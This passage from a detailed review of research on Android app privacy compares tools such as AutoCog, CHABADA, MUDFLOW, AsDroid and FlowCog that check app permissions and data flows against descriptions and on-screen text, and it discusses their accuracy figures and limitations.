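Even for the microphone, readers could infer the permission from only 64.0% of the descriptions of apps that requested it. The figure was 10.0% for placing phone calls, 6.0% for reading the call log, and 2.0% for GET_TASKS, which lets an app see what other apps are running. Qu and colleagues called these last three "hidden permissions" and left them out of the test because so few descriptions contained anything to learn from. AutoCog's high scores therefore apply only to permissions that developers explain fairly often.

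The researchers then ran AutoCog on another 45,811 apps they had collected in May 2014. Only 9.1% had no questionable permission. The rest were not necessarily spying on anyone, since storage probably accounts for much of the result. About 80% of the apps in the 2013 collection declared the storage permission, and readers found no explanation for it in 61% of the descriptions they checked. If the 2014 apps were similar, storage alone would have given about half of them a questionable permission. Many developers presumably thought it too obvious to mention that their app saves files.

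Developers who published more apps tended to have fewer questionable permissions per app (a rank correlation of −0.405). Qu and colleagues suggest that these developers are more experienced and more likely to work in a company. Popular apps also had slightly fewer questionable permissions, but the correlation was only about −0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the rankings.

### When common practice looks like a need

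AutoCog's main weakness is that it learns which permissions developers usually request. If a permission is common among apps with a certain function, AutoCog treats it as required for that function, even if most of those apps could do without it.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that if many antivirus apps request GET_TASKS, AutoCog may associate "antivirus" with that permission even if there is no direct relationship. They say this could be an advantage, because the method may pick up implicit relationships that human readers easily miss. In their sample, readers could infer GET_TASKS from 2% of the descriptions, while AutoCog found support for it in 18%.

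The reply is plausible for antivirus software. A program that looks for malware has a reason to check which apps are running, and many readers would not think of that reason. But AutoCog would find the same association if antivirus developers had all copied the permission from the same online tutorial. Judged by the readers' labels, at most two of every 18 reports were correct, a precision of 11%. The other 16 could be errors or real links that the readers missed. Finding out would require examining the apps' code, which the researchers did not do.

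Stowaway's results suggest that this could happen in practice, because many developers made the same mistakes, such as requesting the camera permission only to open the phone's own camera app. If enough developers do this, AutoCog will treat "take a photo" as evidence that an app needs the camera permission and will accept the same unnecessary request from the next app. It is therefore least likely to detect the most common kinds of overprivilege.

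One of the paper's sample pairs may be a case of this. AutoCog learned to associate "beat" and "Facebook friend" with READ_CONTACTS, evidently because games that let players compete with their Facebook friends often requested access to the phone's contacts. But a game can get a list of Facebook friends from Facebook, so it's not clear why it would need the phone's contacts.

Comparison with human readers offers only limited protection against such errors, because readers may make the same assumption. For example, a person as well as a program may infer from a sentence about playing against friends that an app needs access to contacts. Qu and colleagues also argue that malicious developers won't distort the training data because most apps are not malicious. They are probably right, but careless developers are much more common and could also distort the data.

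### Keywords and code

Watanabe and colleagues (2015) addressed part of this problem in their keyword system, ACODE, by correlating words with the resources that an app's code accesses. If a developer declares a permission that the app's code doesn't use, the declaration need not influence the keywords.

The text analysis is much simpler than AutoCog's. According to the project page at Waseda University, the researchers extracted ten keywords in English and ten in Chinese for each of 11 permissions. They did not need labelled descriptions to find the keywords, so they could analyse 200,000 apps. To check the results, they labelled 1,000 descriptions in each language for each of three permissions.

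ACODE does not parse sentences, so it has no parsing errors, but it also can't use grammar to tell different meanings of a word apart. Its more important contribution was to ask why descriptions fail to mention sensitive resources. The researchers found four main factors:

- App-building services add permissions and code that an app does not need.
- Some prolific developers put unnecessary permissions and code into many apps.
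- Developers tend not to mention secondary functions.
- Third-party libraries access resources for their own purposes.

Better text analysis can't correct any of these. The first two also limit what ACODE's code analysis can do about overprivilege, since an app may contain unnecessary code along with the unnecessary permission.

### Neural networks with different teachers

Later researchers replaced keywords and phrase pairs with neural networks. These networks differ in design and, more importantly, in what they were trained to predict.

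In *Understanding Privacy Awareness in Android App Descriptions Using Deep Learning*, Feichtner and Gruber (2020) trained a neural network to predict an app's declared permissions directly from its description. The network scores each of nine groups of dangerous permissions, based on single words and combinations of up to three words anywhere in the description. The researchers used 77,758 apps and set aside 1,000 of them for testing. A prediction counted as correct if the app requested the permission, whether or not the description explained it.

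Across the nine groups, the network averaged 77% precision and 56% recall. Precision was highest for storage, at 93%, although most apps request that permission. It was lowest for the calendar, at 55%, with a recall of 24%. The abstract gives a precision range of 71% to 93%, which excludes the calendar (55%) and the call log (70%).

Feichtner and Gruber attribute the low recall to poor descriptions, many of which contain no phrases about the permissions their apps request. That is a reasonable explanation, but the network can also give a high score to a permission that the description doesn't mention. The description of the food delivery app Lieferheld said that the app used the camera to scan voucher codes, but it did not mention storage. The network still gave storage a score of 71%, which the researchers attribute to apps with the camera permission often requesting storage too. A warning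 system based on this score could fail to flag the storage permission, even though the description doesn't explain it.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2019) instead trained their network, *AC-Net*, on sentences that people had labelled. It can assign several permissions to the same sentence, and they report that it predicted permissions over 24.5% better than the best previous method. Their dataset contains about 24,700 sentences from 1,415 popular apps. Because people decided which sentences explained which permissions, the network does not learn directly from unnecessary declarations, though it does learn the labellers' mistakes.

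Researchers at Hacettepe University in Ankara and their colleagues examined these mistakes more closely. Alecakir and colleagues added attention, which weights each word by how much it should contribute to the result. One of their models classifies individual sentences, and the other combines all the sentences of a description before deciding.

They measured performance with PR-AUC, a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of positive examples. On AC-Net's data, the sentence model did about as well as AC-Net. Both scored 0.50 for the microphone, where random guessing would score about 0.01. For storage, the sentence model did worse, scoring 0.58 to AC-Net's 0.66.

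In a description-level comparison, considering the whole description raised the score from 0.74 to 0.80 for the microphone and from 0.84 to 0.93 for the calendar, but did not improve it for contacts or storage. Clues may appear in several sentences of a description, and the second model can combine them.

These networks no longer depend on a grammar parser, but they still misread sentences. In one test on contacts, the sentence model flagged 121 of 2,472 sentences, of which only 68 were correct according to the labels, a precision of 56%. One false positive described an app that helps users find other apps that read their contacts. Another was "Contact your group to the new boss", which preprocessing had reduced to "contact group new boss" by removing common words, including "your". WHYPER's grammatical analysis was designed to distinguish contacting someone from reading a contact.

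Some of the errors were in the labels. People had marked some sentences about sharing on Facebook as explaining access to contacts, but not other, very similar sentences. Alecakir and colleagues also found contradictions in WHYPER's data, where one sentence about a voice recorder was marked as explaining the microphone permission and another was not.

A new dataset, DesRe, based its labels on Android's developer guide. Under this rule, "share via social media" does not explain READ_CONTACTS, because the app only passes the message to another app. The labels therefore better reflect whether a function needs a permission. However, the labellers judged only the text, so they couldn't know whether a particular app implemented sharing this way.

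The sentence model scored higher on DesRe than on AC-Net's data, which Alecakir and colleagues attribute to DesRe's consistent labels. For contacts and the microphone, the higher score may also reflect DesRe's larger share of permission sentences. The storage result is better evidence for their explanation, because the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74 even though permission sentences for storage were rarer in DesRe.

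### Looking for the missing information elsewhere

User reviews may mention functions that an app's description omits. Alecakir, Kabukcu and colleagues tested this idea in *Discovering Inconsistencies between Requested Permissions and Application Metadata by using Deep Learning*. When their model found little support for a permission in the description, it also used the three reviews that users had rated most useful.

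This raised the PR-AUC for contacts from 0.41 to 0.53 and for the microphone from 0.15 to 0.21, but lowered it for storage from 0.56 to 0.47. The model was already weak without reviews because the researchers had trained it on whole descriptions and had relatively few of them. Its microphone score without reviews was not much better than guessing. The experiment shows that reviews can add useful information, but not that they do so reliably. A new app also has no reviews, so this method can't help its first users.

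Because descriptions contain so little information about permissions, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Fidelity of Description in Android Apps With Category-Based Common Permissions*, add permissions that are common in an app's category. This may well improve predictions of what an app will request. But it brings back AutoCog's problem in a stronger form, because a permission can now appear normal for an app even when nothing in the app's own description supports it.

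### Language models

A large language model can interpret a sentence without a hand-built vocabulary or a separate grammar parser, and can use general knowledge about what apps do. It should therefore make fewer of the reading errors described above. The recent studies below use language models for related tasks but do not repeat AutoCog's test, so they do not measure the improvement.

*PrivacyAssist* (Nguyen, Di Tullio and colleagues, 2026) compares the permissions a user has granted with the app's description and its Data Safety declaration, where developers state on Google Play which kinds of data their app collects and shares. The system uses Llama-3-8B, a small language model that the researchers could run on their own server. Before the model answers, the system looks up Google's definitions of the relevant permissions and data types and adds them to the model's input.

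Two hundred participants chose 2,347 distinct apps. PrivacyAssist found that the permissions and the Data Safety declaration fully matched in only 16% of them. Four master's students then checked 100 apps, 25 each. The system's results were accurate for 90 apps and included some false reports for the other ten, and the students found nothing it had missed. Without the added definitions, its rate of false reports was about 35%. Background knowledge made a large difference to this model, though only one student checked each app.

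The 16% figure needs some caution because PrivacyAssist counts it as a mismatch when a developer declares data for which the app has no permission. This is often not a contradiction, since an app can collect a purchase history or the text that users type into it without any Android permission. In 563 apps, PrivacyAssist found only this kind of mismatch. Counting them as consistent would raise the share of consistent apps from 16% to 40%.

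In the paper's example, PrivacyAssist warns that Facebook can access the call history although the developer does not mention this. Facebook's declaration lists all 14 categories of data that the system uses, but none is specifically for call logs. The model compared the lists correctly, but the warning depends on a category that the developer could not select. Such warnings matter because 73% of participants said they would cancel an installation after receiving one.

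Researchers have also applied language models to texts that app developers did not write. *Bamboo* (2025) uses them to work out from Android's code and documentation which permissions each function requires. *The Cost of Convenience* (2026) concerns loan apps and the rules that limit their access to data. Google lists the permissions it bans for such apps, but national regulations often use ordinary language, such as "shall not access contacts". The study used three language models to translate these clauses into Android permissions. Part of the analysis considered only prohibitions that apply even if the user consents, so a loan app could break one even if it honestly explained why it wanted the address book.

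Even when an app explains a permission request as it makes it, the explanation can leave out information. *SCOPE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 popular apps from the Chinese market. Trained researchers used each app for at least five minutes, recorded its permission requests and logged its calls to sensitive APIs. They found no explanation for 158 of 1,031 requests (15%). Of the other 873 requests, 246 (28%) had incomplete explanations, particularly about access by third-party code. The true number of incomplete explanations is probably higher, because the researchers did not trigger every function of every app.

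Wang and colleagues then built a system of language-model agents to automate the assessment. It extracted explanations from screenshots with 98% accuracy. It also analysed apps' API calls to infer what they used a permission for, and was right 92% of the time. In the manual study, one navigation app clearly explained that it used location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles. The researchers found from the logged calls that a ByteDance advertising library was also reading the location in the background, which the explanation did not mention.

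## CHABADA: comparing apps whose descriptions are alike

WhatsApp and a guide called London Restaurants Bars & Pubs both sent the user's phone number, device identifier and account details off the phone. In the keynote talk *Mining Apps for Anomalies*, Zeller uses the pair to argue that the same behaviour can be normal in a messaging app and abnormal in a travel app. A fixed list of bad behaviour could not make this distinction, because it would flag both apps or neither.

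CHABADA, a system that Zeller helped build at Saarland University, uses descriptions only to find similar apps. It then looks for apps whose code calls functions that are rare in their group (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, 2014). A hiking app can therefore pass without mentioning location, as long as most apps with similar descriptions use location too. WHYPER and AutoCog, by contrast, look for words in the description that explain a permission.

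### From descriptions to groups of apps

During the winter and spring of 2013, Gorla and colleagues repeatedly downloaded the 150 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 30 categories, 32,136 apps in all. They deleted non-English paragraphs from the descriptions, removed common words such as "the", and cut the remaining words to their stems, so that "playing" and "player" both became "plai". They then discarded apps whose descriptions had fewer than ten words left and apps that used no sensitive API, which left 22,521 apps.

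To find out what the descriptions were about, the researchers used Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. Each group is called a topic, and LDA treats every text as a mixture of topics, ignoring word order. It needs only the texts and the number of topics, which the researchers set at 30 to match the number of store categories. LDA does not name the topics. The researchers named one "navigation and travel" because its words included "map", "track", "gps" and "travel".

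According to its description, the London Restaurants app finds every type of food, shows places on a map and gives directions. LDA assigned the description to "navigation and travel" with a probability of 59.8%, to "food and recipes" with 19.9%, and to "travel", a separate topic that includes words such as "city" and "guide", with 14.0%. The researchers allowed each app at most four topics and ignored any with a probability below 5%.

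They then grouped apps with similar mixtures using K-means, a common clustering method. K-means starts with K centre points and assigns each app to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its apps and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The paper illustrates this with four apps and four topics:

| App | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
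| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With two clusters, K-means puts A with C and B with D. The distance between A and C is about 0.24, while A is more than 1 away from both B and D.

Someone still has to choose K. Gorla and colleagues tried values up to 120 and compared the results by their silhouette, which measures how well each app fits its cluster. If *a* is an app's average distance to the others in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the apps in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is:

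`s = (b − a) / max(a, b)`

A value near 1 means that the app fits its cluster well, and a value near −1 means that it belongs in another. App A scores about 0.76. The average over all apps was highest with 32 clusters, which ranged in size from 180 to 1,453 apps. Some clusters match no store category, such as one of apps for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi connections and another of apps that do little except display ads. London Restaurants was assigned to a cluster of 1,273 navigation and travel apps.

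### Finding the odd one out

CHABADA disassembles each app and lists the sensitive APIs that its code calls, using the map between functions and permissions that Felt, Chin and colleagues made for Stowaway. It counts an API only if the app also declares the corresponding permission. Gorla and colleagues say that this removes calls made only by third-party libraries, but an advertising library's calls still count if the developer has declared the permissions for them.

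The researchers preferred functions to permissions because one permission can cover several functions, and because many apps declare permissions they don't use. For each cluster, they trained a one-class support vector machine. An ordinary support vector machine learns a boundary between two kinds of labelled examples, such as harmless and malicious apps. The one-class version learns a boundary around most examples of a single kind. Each example is a list of ones and zeros that records which sensitive APIs an app calls. CHABADA ranks the apps in a cluster by their distance from the boundary, and those furthest outside are its top outliers.

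London Restaurants used 18 sensitive APIs. Most concerned location and Internet access, as expected of a travel app. It was an outlier because it also used three functions that return the accounts on the phone, the device identifier and the phone number. According to Gorla and colleagues, the app covertly sent this information and the user's location to its advertising service, which the description does not mention. CHABADA records only that an app contains certain calls, so the researchers must have traced the transfer another way.

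Users had accepted the app's permissions when they installed it, but the researchers doubt that a line about account access would have alarmed anyone. They say the app may be malware and its behaviour is certainly unexpected.

### What the top outliers were

To see whether unusual apps were also suspicious, Gorla and colleagues took the top five outliers from each cluster, 160 apps in all. One of the researchers read the apps' descriptions, examined the APIs they used and inspected their code. The researcher classed an app as malicious if it used sensitive APIs in ways that were unadvertised and against its users' interests, and as dubious if the behaviour was unadvertised but not necessarily harmful. The researcher gave apps the benefit of the doubt and rated 42 (26%) malicious, 20 (13%) dubious and 98 (61%) benign.

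Much of the malicious behaviour came from advertising libraries that collected phone numbers, device identifiers, locations and e-mail addresses. The same libraries appeared in several mosquito repellent and wallpaper apps and in a gallery of wedding ideas. The dubious apps included a version of the card game UNO that read the user's location and the official app of the musical *Wicked*, which could record audio, and neither app's description explained why.

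The results differed widely between clusters. All five top outliers in the advertisements cluster were malicious, while 12 of the 32 clusters had no malicious apps in their top five. The navigation and travel cluster was one of the 12, with one dubious app and four benign ones. So either London Restaurants was not in its cluster's top five, or the assessor did not rate it malicious, even though other apps got that rating for sending similar data to advertisers. Malicious apps were evidently hard to distinguish from dubious ones.

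Gorla and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one assessor from their own team risks bias. In response, they published the whole dataset, which can be downloaded from Saarland University's *About CHABADA* page. A more serious gap is that nobody assessed a comparison group of 160 randomly chosen apps in the same way, so the experiment can't show how much of the 26% is due to CHABADA's ranking and how much to the general state of free apps in 2013.

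### Malware with borrowed descriptions

A second experiment tested CHABADA on known malware. The researchers started with more than 1,200 malicious Android apps that had no descriptions. Many were repackaged, meaning that an attacker had taken an existing app, added malicious code and distributed the result. The researchers searched Google Play for matching originals, checked the matches by hand and used the originals' descriptions. This gave them 172 malicious apps with English descriptions.

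They trained a one-class support vector machine for each cluster on 90% of the Google Play apps, leaving out those they had just rated malicious. They then tested it on the remaining 10% and the 172 malicious apps, and repeated this ten times with different test sets. Because the training data contained no known malware, every attack was new to the classifier. They also ran the test with two other ways of grouping the apps:

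| Grouping | Malicious apps flagged | Google Play apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All apps together | 24% | 15% |
| Google Play's 30 categories | 47% | 16% |
| CHABADA's 32 clusters | 56% | 16% |

Comparing an app with its peers clearly helps. Google's categories provide much of the benefit, and CHABADA's clusters catch about 15 more of the 172 apps than those do. The test on all apps together probably exaggerates the effect of grouping, because the researchers also gave the classifier the words of the descriptions as features. Thousands of extra words could easily have obscured the differences in API use.

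A false-positive rate of 16% is high for a warning system. In the test, about 7% of the apps were malicious and about 21% of the warnings were correct. If one new app in 100 were malicious, about 3% of the warnings would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates. Some of the warnings counted as false may have been justified, though, since the researchers had inspected only a small fraction of the Google Play apps they treated as benign. They present CHABADA as a complement to ordinary malware detectors, which recognise known attacks but can miss new ones.

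### What changed in the follow-up

The group soon published an improved version. Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues (2014), in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalies*, report that it flagged 74% of the same malicious apps with 11% false positives, compared with 56% and 15% before. (The 15% should be 16%, going by the detailed results in both papers.)

One change was to give more weight to rare functions. Nearly every app uses the Internet, so an Internet call reveals little, while a call that sends text messages is more informative. For each API *a*, the new version calculates a weight within the cluster:

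`W(a) = log(N / df(a))`

N is the number of apps in the cluster, and df(a) is the number of those apps that call API a. With natural logarithms, in a cluster of 1,000 apps, an API called by 900 apps gets a weight of about 0.1, while one called by five gets 5.3.

The researchers also replaced the method for ranking outliers. An app's anomaly score is now its average distance to the five apps in its cluster whose API use is most similar. An analyst can see which calls contributed most to the score, which makes a warning easier to check. The official app of the New York Jets, an American football team, stood out from other sports apps partly because it could send text messages and run shell commands.

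For malware detection, CHABADA still uses a one-class support vector machine, but it first removes the outliers from the training data so that they don't stretch the boundary. Kuznetsov and colleagues also adjusted the kernel size, which controls how tightly the boundary fits the training apps. Their detailed results make it possible to add the changes one at a time:

| Version | Malicious apps flagged | False positives |
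|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.4% | 15.9% |
| With weights for rare APIs | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Also without outliers in training | 72.6% | 11.0% |
| Also with adjusted kernel size | 73.7% | 11.0% |

Removing outliers made the largest difference, and adjusting the kernel added about one percentage point. The comparison is approximate because the last two versions also differ in their limit on how many training apps may fall outside the boundary. With a looser limit, the final version flagged 81% of the malicious apps, but false positives rose to 19%.

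The fall in false positives is less impressive than it looks, because Kuznetsov and colleagues removed outliers from the whole collection of benign apps before dividing it into training and test sets. The test therefore included all the malicious apps but few of the unusual benign ones, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The researchers say that the removed apps end up in a "grey area", where CHABADA considers them suspicious but does not classify them as malicious. They don't say how many apps were removed. The printed formula for turning scores into probabilities gives every app with an above-average score some probability of being an outlier, and the researchers say that CHABADA reports all such apps. If the filter worked that way, the grey area was large.

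### Do similar descriptions mean similar behaviour?

CHABADA assumes that apps with similar descriptions should behave similarly, but many legitimate apps don't. SoundCloud's description said that users could record and share their own music, but CHABADA flagged it because few apps in its cluster recorded audio. It also flagged Llama, which changes the ringtone according to the user's location and appointments, because other apps for personalising a phone rarely used location or appointment data.

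CHABADA sometimes compared an app with the wrong peers. It grouped SlideIT, a keyboard app, with language apps because more than half of the app's description was about the languages it supported. It also grouped Hamster Life, a game about training a pet, with religious wallpapers.

This may be acceptable for a store with trained reviewers. Assessing a benign app took about two minutes and assessing any other app took up to five, so checking all 160 outliers would have taken at most about eight and a half hours. Gorla and colleagues' suggestion that end users could also run CHABADA for their own protection is less convincing, because most users can't inspect code to find out which warnings to ignore.

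Peer comparison works even less well when most of the apps being compared behave badly. The cluster of apps about money included many gambling games, and several apps in it contained advertising libraries that collected sensitive information. CHABADA flagged two poker games by the same developer, Mr. Will's Stud Poker and Mr. Will's Draw Poker, because they did *not* access such information. The researchers concede that CHABADA can't tell whether an app is good or bad, "only if it is common or not". AutoCog has a similar weakness.

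Gorla and colleagues reply that they studied only free apps, which often depend on advertising. They argue that adding paid apps would make the standard of normal behaviour stricter and improve the results. This seems plausible for the collection as a whole, but it would not help in a cluster where almost every app is free. They also assume that most users would consider legitimate what most apps in a well-maintained store do. Their own study gives reason to doubt this, and they suggest that surveys of users' expectations could supplement the comparison.

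According to Gorla and colleagues, London Restaurants would have joined the advertisements cluster, and would no longer have been an outlier, if its description had openly stated what the app did. That makes sense if the aim is to find surprising behavior. But the app would still have sent the same data to the same advertiser, and what other apps in that cluster do would not settle whether anyone should allow it.

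Static analysis, which examines code without running it, adds another uncertainty because code can contain calls that never run. CHABADA excludes some of these because it counts a call only if the app also declares the matching permission, but it still counts those that an app-building service adds together with the permission. It can also miss calls made through reflection. The researchers answer that attempts to hide calls might themselves make an app stand out, and they propose running apps automatically to observe what they do.

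The developer also influences the comparison by choosing the words in the description. Unlike WHYPER, LDA ignores grammar, so a list of search terms counts as much as a sentence. The description of London Restaurants ended with such a list, which included "street view" and "navigation". A developer who wants to collect contacts could add lines about chatting, sharing and inviting friends until the app joins a cluster where reading contacts is common.

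Gorla and colleagues don't list deliberate manipulation among CHABADA's limitations, and their malware test doesn't measure it. The malicious apps in that test had the original apps' descriptions, which the attackers had not written to suit the added code. An attacker who knew about CHABADA could choose an original from a cluster where the malicious calls were already common. Changing the description has limits, since a torch app that described itself mainly as a messenger would attract few people looking for a torch. But many apps can plausibly add a chat or sharing function.

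### From function calls to data flows

A list of API calls doesn't show where the data goes. An app that reads the phone number to fill in a registration form and one that sends it to an advertiser may call the same function. In *Mining Apps for Abnormal Usage of Sensitive Data*, Avdiienko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2015) therefore used a system called MUDFLOW (Mining Unusual Data Flow) to compare data flows.

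MUDFLOW uses taint analysis, which marks data from a sensitive source, such as the function that returns the device identifier. It follows the data through variables and function calls until it reaches a sink, such as a function that opens a web connection or sends a text message. Twitter's app passed account information to functions that manage accounts and synchronise data across devices. One malicious app, danti604, passed the device and subscriber identifiers to a web connection, which was very unusual among benign apps.

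MUDFLOW also changed the peer groups, comparing apps that use the same kind of source, such as location or account information, rather than apps with similar descriptions. For each kind of source an app uses, it measures how far the app's flows differ from those of its five nearest benign neighbours. A one-class support vector machine then uses the combined scores to classify the app.

Avdiienko and colleagues trained and tested MUDFLOW on 2,866 popular free apps from Google Play, and also tested it on 15,338 malicious apps. It flagged 86.4% of the malicious apps, with 18.7% false positives. It flagged 90.1% of the 10,552 malicious apps in which the analysis found sensitive data reaching a sensitive sink.

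These figures can't be compared directly with CHABADA's 74%, because the tests used different apps. Within the study, when the researchers gave the classifier only the source functions that each app called, without the flows, it still flagged 81.7% of the malicious apps, with 17.5% false positives. Adding the flows raised the detection rate by less than five percentage points and caused slightly more false alarms. Computing the flows took two months on a server with 730 gigabytes of memory, and some apps took more than 24 hours.

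The researchers argue that a classifier without flows would be easy to fool, because an attacker could take an app that already reads the phone's location and send the location somewhere else without adding a new source. MUDFLOW flagged 93 of 96 repackaged apps, but the researchers don't report how the simpler classifier performed on them.

MUDFLOW also ignores flows that stay entirely within any of 12 listed advertising libraries. Avdiienko and colleagues assumed that these libraries were trustworthy, and worried that such common flows would make malicious ones harder to detect. Yet London Restaurants sent its users' data to an advertising service. The list omits Airpush, which Gorla and colleagues name as a company that pays developers for sensitive information, but MUDFLOW would still ignore a transfer within a listed library, even if the user did not expect it.

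Because MUDFLOW doesn't use descriptions, a developer can't influence its peer groups by choosing words. But it also can't take into account that sending a phone number to a server may be reasonable for a messenger and odd for a restaurant guide. The researchers planned to combine the two approaches by looking for unusual flows among apps with similar descriptions. *Detecting Behavior Anomalies in Graphical User Interfaces* (Avdiienko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2017) later applied the search for outliers to individual buttons and other screen elements, comparing their text with the functions they trigger.

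## Checking each sensitive action against its screen, data flow and privacy policy

A messaging app may read the phone's contacts when the user taps "Invite a friend", and read them again, without telling the user, every time it starts. Both uses need READ_CONTACTS, and one sentence in the app's description about inviting friends explains that permission, so WHYPER and AutoCog would raise no warning. CHABADA would probably miss the second use too, because the app calls the same function both times and other messaging apps also call it.

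Justifying a permission is easier than justifying a particular use of it. An app's description justifies permission to read contacts if it mentions any function that needs them. A particular use also needs a reason for the app to read the contacts at that moment and to do what it then does with them. App descriptions rarely go into such detail, so several groups of researchers looked at what the user sees when the action happens.

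### Comparing a button with its code

*AsDroid* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) looks for actions that the user would not expect from what is on the screen. It covers sending text messages, placing phone calls, opening web connections and installing other software.

One of their examples is Qiyu, a social networking app with a button labelled "One-Click Register & Login". Tapping it usually opens a web connection, as one would expect. Under some conditions, the same tap makes the app send a text message without the user's knowledge. AsDroid detects this in four steps:

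1. It finds the places in the code that perform one of the four actions.
2. It traces the function calls back to the function that started them, such as the one that Android runs when the user taps the button.
3. It takes the button's text from the app's layout files, along with the text of the surrounding dialog or screen, since the button itself may be labelled only "OK".
4. It checks in a dictionary whether any of these words suit the action.

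The dictionary lists "register" and "login" for web connections but not for text messages, so AsDroid reports only the message. Huang and colleagues built the dictionary from the screen texts of apps from ordinary app stores. For each action, they found a small set of words that covered all the functions performing it. The set for text messages included "send" with "SMS" and "invite" with "friend". It also included "OK" and "register", which they removed by hand, because some of the training apps were malware.

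AsDroid makes some exceptions to avoid false alarms. It accepts an unannounced text message if the app saves a copy to the user's mailbox, although the user then learns of the message only after paying for it. It also accepts an unannounced web connection if the app displays what it receives. An app could therefore send the user's phone number to an advertising server and pass the test by showing the advertisement that comes back.

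The researchers tested AsDroid on 182 apps, 96 of them from a collection of suspected malware and the rest from Google Play and the Chinese store Wandoujia. All had permission to send messages, place calls or install software. To check the results, they ran the apps where they could and read the code where they couldn't. AsDroid flagged 113 apps, 85 of them correctly, and missed another 11. It therefore found 89% of the apps with hidden actions, but it also flagged about a third of the others. The results for individual actions vary considerably:

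| Action | Reported as hidden | Wrong reports | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web connection | 218 | 54 | 12 |
| Text message | 105 | 5 | 2 |
| Phone call | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Installation | 4 | 0 | 7 |

AsDroid was most reliable for text messages, which few apps have reason to send without telling the user. Most of the wrong reports about web connections came from advertising libraries that saved an ad to a file and displayed it later, which the analysis could not follow. The results may be somewhat too favourable because the test included the apps used to build AsDroid's dictionary.

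In the infected calendar app iCalendar, AsDroid catches an action that an analysis of data flows would miss. Tapping the screen changes the background picture, but when the app's tap counter reaches five, the app also sends a message that subscribes the user to a premium-rate service. The message contains no personal data, so a tool that looks for leaks would find nothing. AsDroid reports it because the picture has no text suggesting that tapping it would send a message.

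### Relating a data flow to the words around it

AsDroid records that an app opens a web connection, but not what the app sends. *FlowCog* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2018) starts from data flows, as MUDFLOW does, and checks whether the app tells the user enough to expect each one.

S3 World Phone, an app for international calls, reads the phone's number, enters it in a registration form and sends it to the company's server when the user taps "Submit". FlowCog examines this flow as follows:

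1. FlowDroid, an existing analysis tool, traces the phone number from the function that reads it to the function that sends it.
2. FlowCog looks for events that can start the flow, such as the tap on "Submit", and conditions that can stop it, such as a check that the password is strong enough.
3. It identifies the screen elements involved, here the button and the form's fields, and collects their text and other text from the same layout, including a tip about registering with a mobile number. It also uses text recognition on images and an image search for icons without text.
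4. It compares all this text, together with the app's description, with Android's documentation for the two functions at the ends of the flow.

FlowCog compares the two texts using two classifiers. One learns from labelled flows which words and phrases tend to accompany a justified flow. The other measures how close the texts are in meaning, which helps when there are few labelled examples. FlowCog combines their scores to decide whether the flow is justified.

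Pan and colleagues collected 4,500 apps from Google Play and 1,500 malicious apps. FlowDroid finished analysing only 1,885 of the 6,000 within the 20-minute limit per app, and found flows in 616 of these. Three graduate students installed the apps and judged whether each of the 2,342 flows was justified. They agreed on every one, rating 1,363 justified and 979 unjustified. The researchers conclude that people rarely differ on such questions. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the contradictory labels that Alecakir and colleagues found in other datasets, and the paper does not show that ordinary users would judge the same way.

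FlowCog was trained on 1,100 of the flows and classified the other 1,242. Its precision was 90.1% and its recall 93.1%, with *justified* flows as the positive class. Its recall on unjustified flows is more useful for judging how well it catches leaks. It recognised 456 of those 529 flows, or 86%, and classified the other 73 as justified.

The researchers also varied the text that FlowCog could use:

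| Text used | Flows classified correctly |
|---|---|
| App description only | 81.0% |
| Text around the flow only | 82.5% |
| Description and text around all of the app's flows | 82.2% |
| Description and text around this flow | 90.2% |

Adding the text around the flow in question to the app's description raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, but adding the text around every flow raised it by only about one, because words that explained one flow made others look justified too. This is the best evidence that one text for a whole app is too coarse for judging individual flows.

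The pregnancy app Due Date Calculator had two data flows from a database to the Internet. One sent the user's email address, and the screen showed the words "Send" and "Email Address". The other sent web addresses from a database belonging to Urban Airship, a library the app used to deliver advertisements, and nothing on the screen explained it. FlowCog accepted the first flow and rejected the second, although both used the same permissions. In another app, Home of Ocarina, FlowCog accepted a use of location that the description never mentioned, because the user had tapped a button for a map with directions to the company's headquarters.

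FlowCog was less reliable where developers can express the same need in many ways. It correctly classified 94% of flows involving the phone number but only 79% of those involving location, which developers may explain on screen with words such as "map" or "local weather".

A justified flow can still do harm. SMS Irritate, from the malware collection, floods a chosen phone number with messages. Its screen has fields for the recipient and the number of messages, so FlowCog correctly finds that the user knows what the app will do. But the recipient has not agreed to receive the messages, and FlowCog's finding does not settle whether anyone should grant the app permission to send them.

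APICOG, which Liu, He and colleagues describe in *Correlating UI Contexts with Sensitive API Calls*, checks whether a sensitive API call is legitimate given the screen on which it occurs. Avdiienko and colleagues used their system, BACKSTAGE, to look for unusual buttons, and it detected misleading screen elements with 73% accuracy. *FlowIntent* compares the user's intention with network traffic and was about 91% accurate on 1,002 cases of apps sharing a location.

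### The developer writes the screen too

A developer who writes a misleading description can also mislabel the app's buttons. Huang and colleagues conceded that an app could display the word "send" where it is unrelated to sending a message. They also expected that attackers who know how AsDroid works could create false links between a hidden action and a visible one. They considered the method good enough for the Android malware of 2014, which they thought was still at an early stage.

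In one respect, a developer will find it harder to lie on a screen than in a description, because the words on the screen have to suit what the user wants to do at that moment. Someone who wants a new background picture is unlikely to tap a button labelled "Send SMS". Adding a hidden use to an action the user does want is much easier. Suppose the messaging app's "Find friends" button uploads the contacts to the company's server, and the developer makes the same tap send a copy to a data broker. Both flows begin and end with the same functions and appear beside the same words, so FlowCog would have little basis for accepting one and rejecting the other.

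These systems also can't detect whether the user noticed the text. FlowCog collects words from the whole layout, so a line of small print under a large button may be enough to justify a flow.

### Actions without a screen

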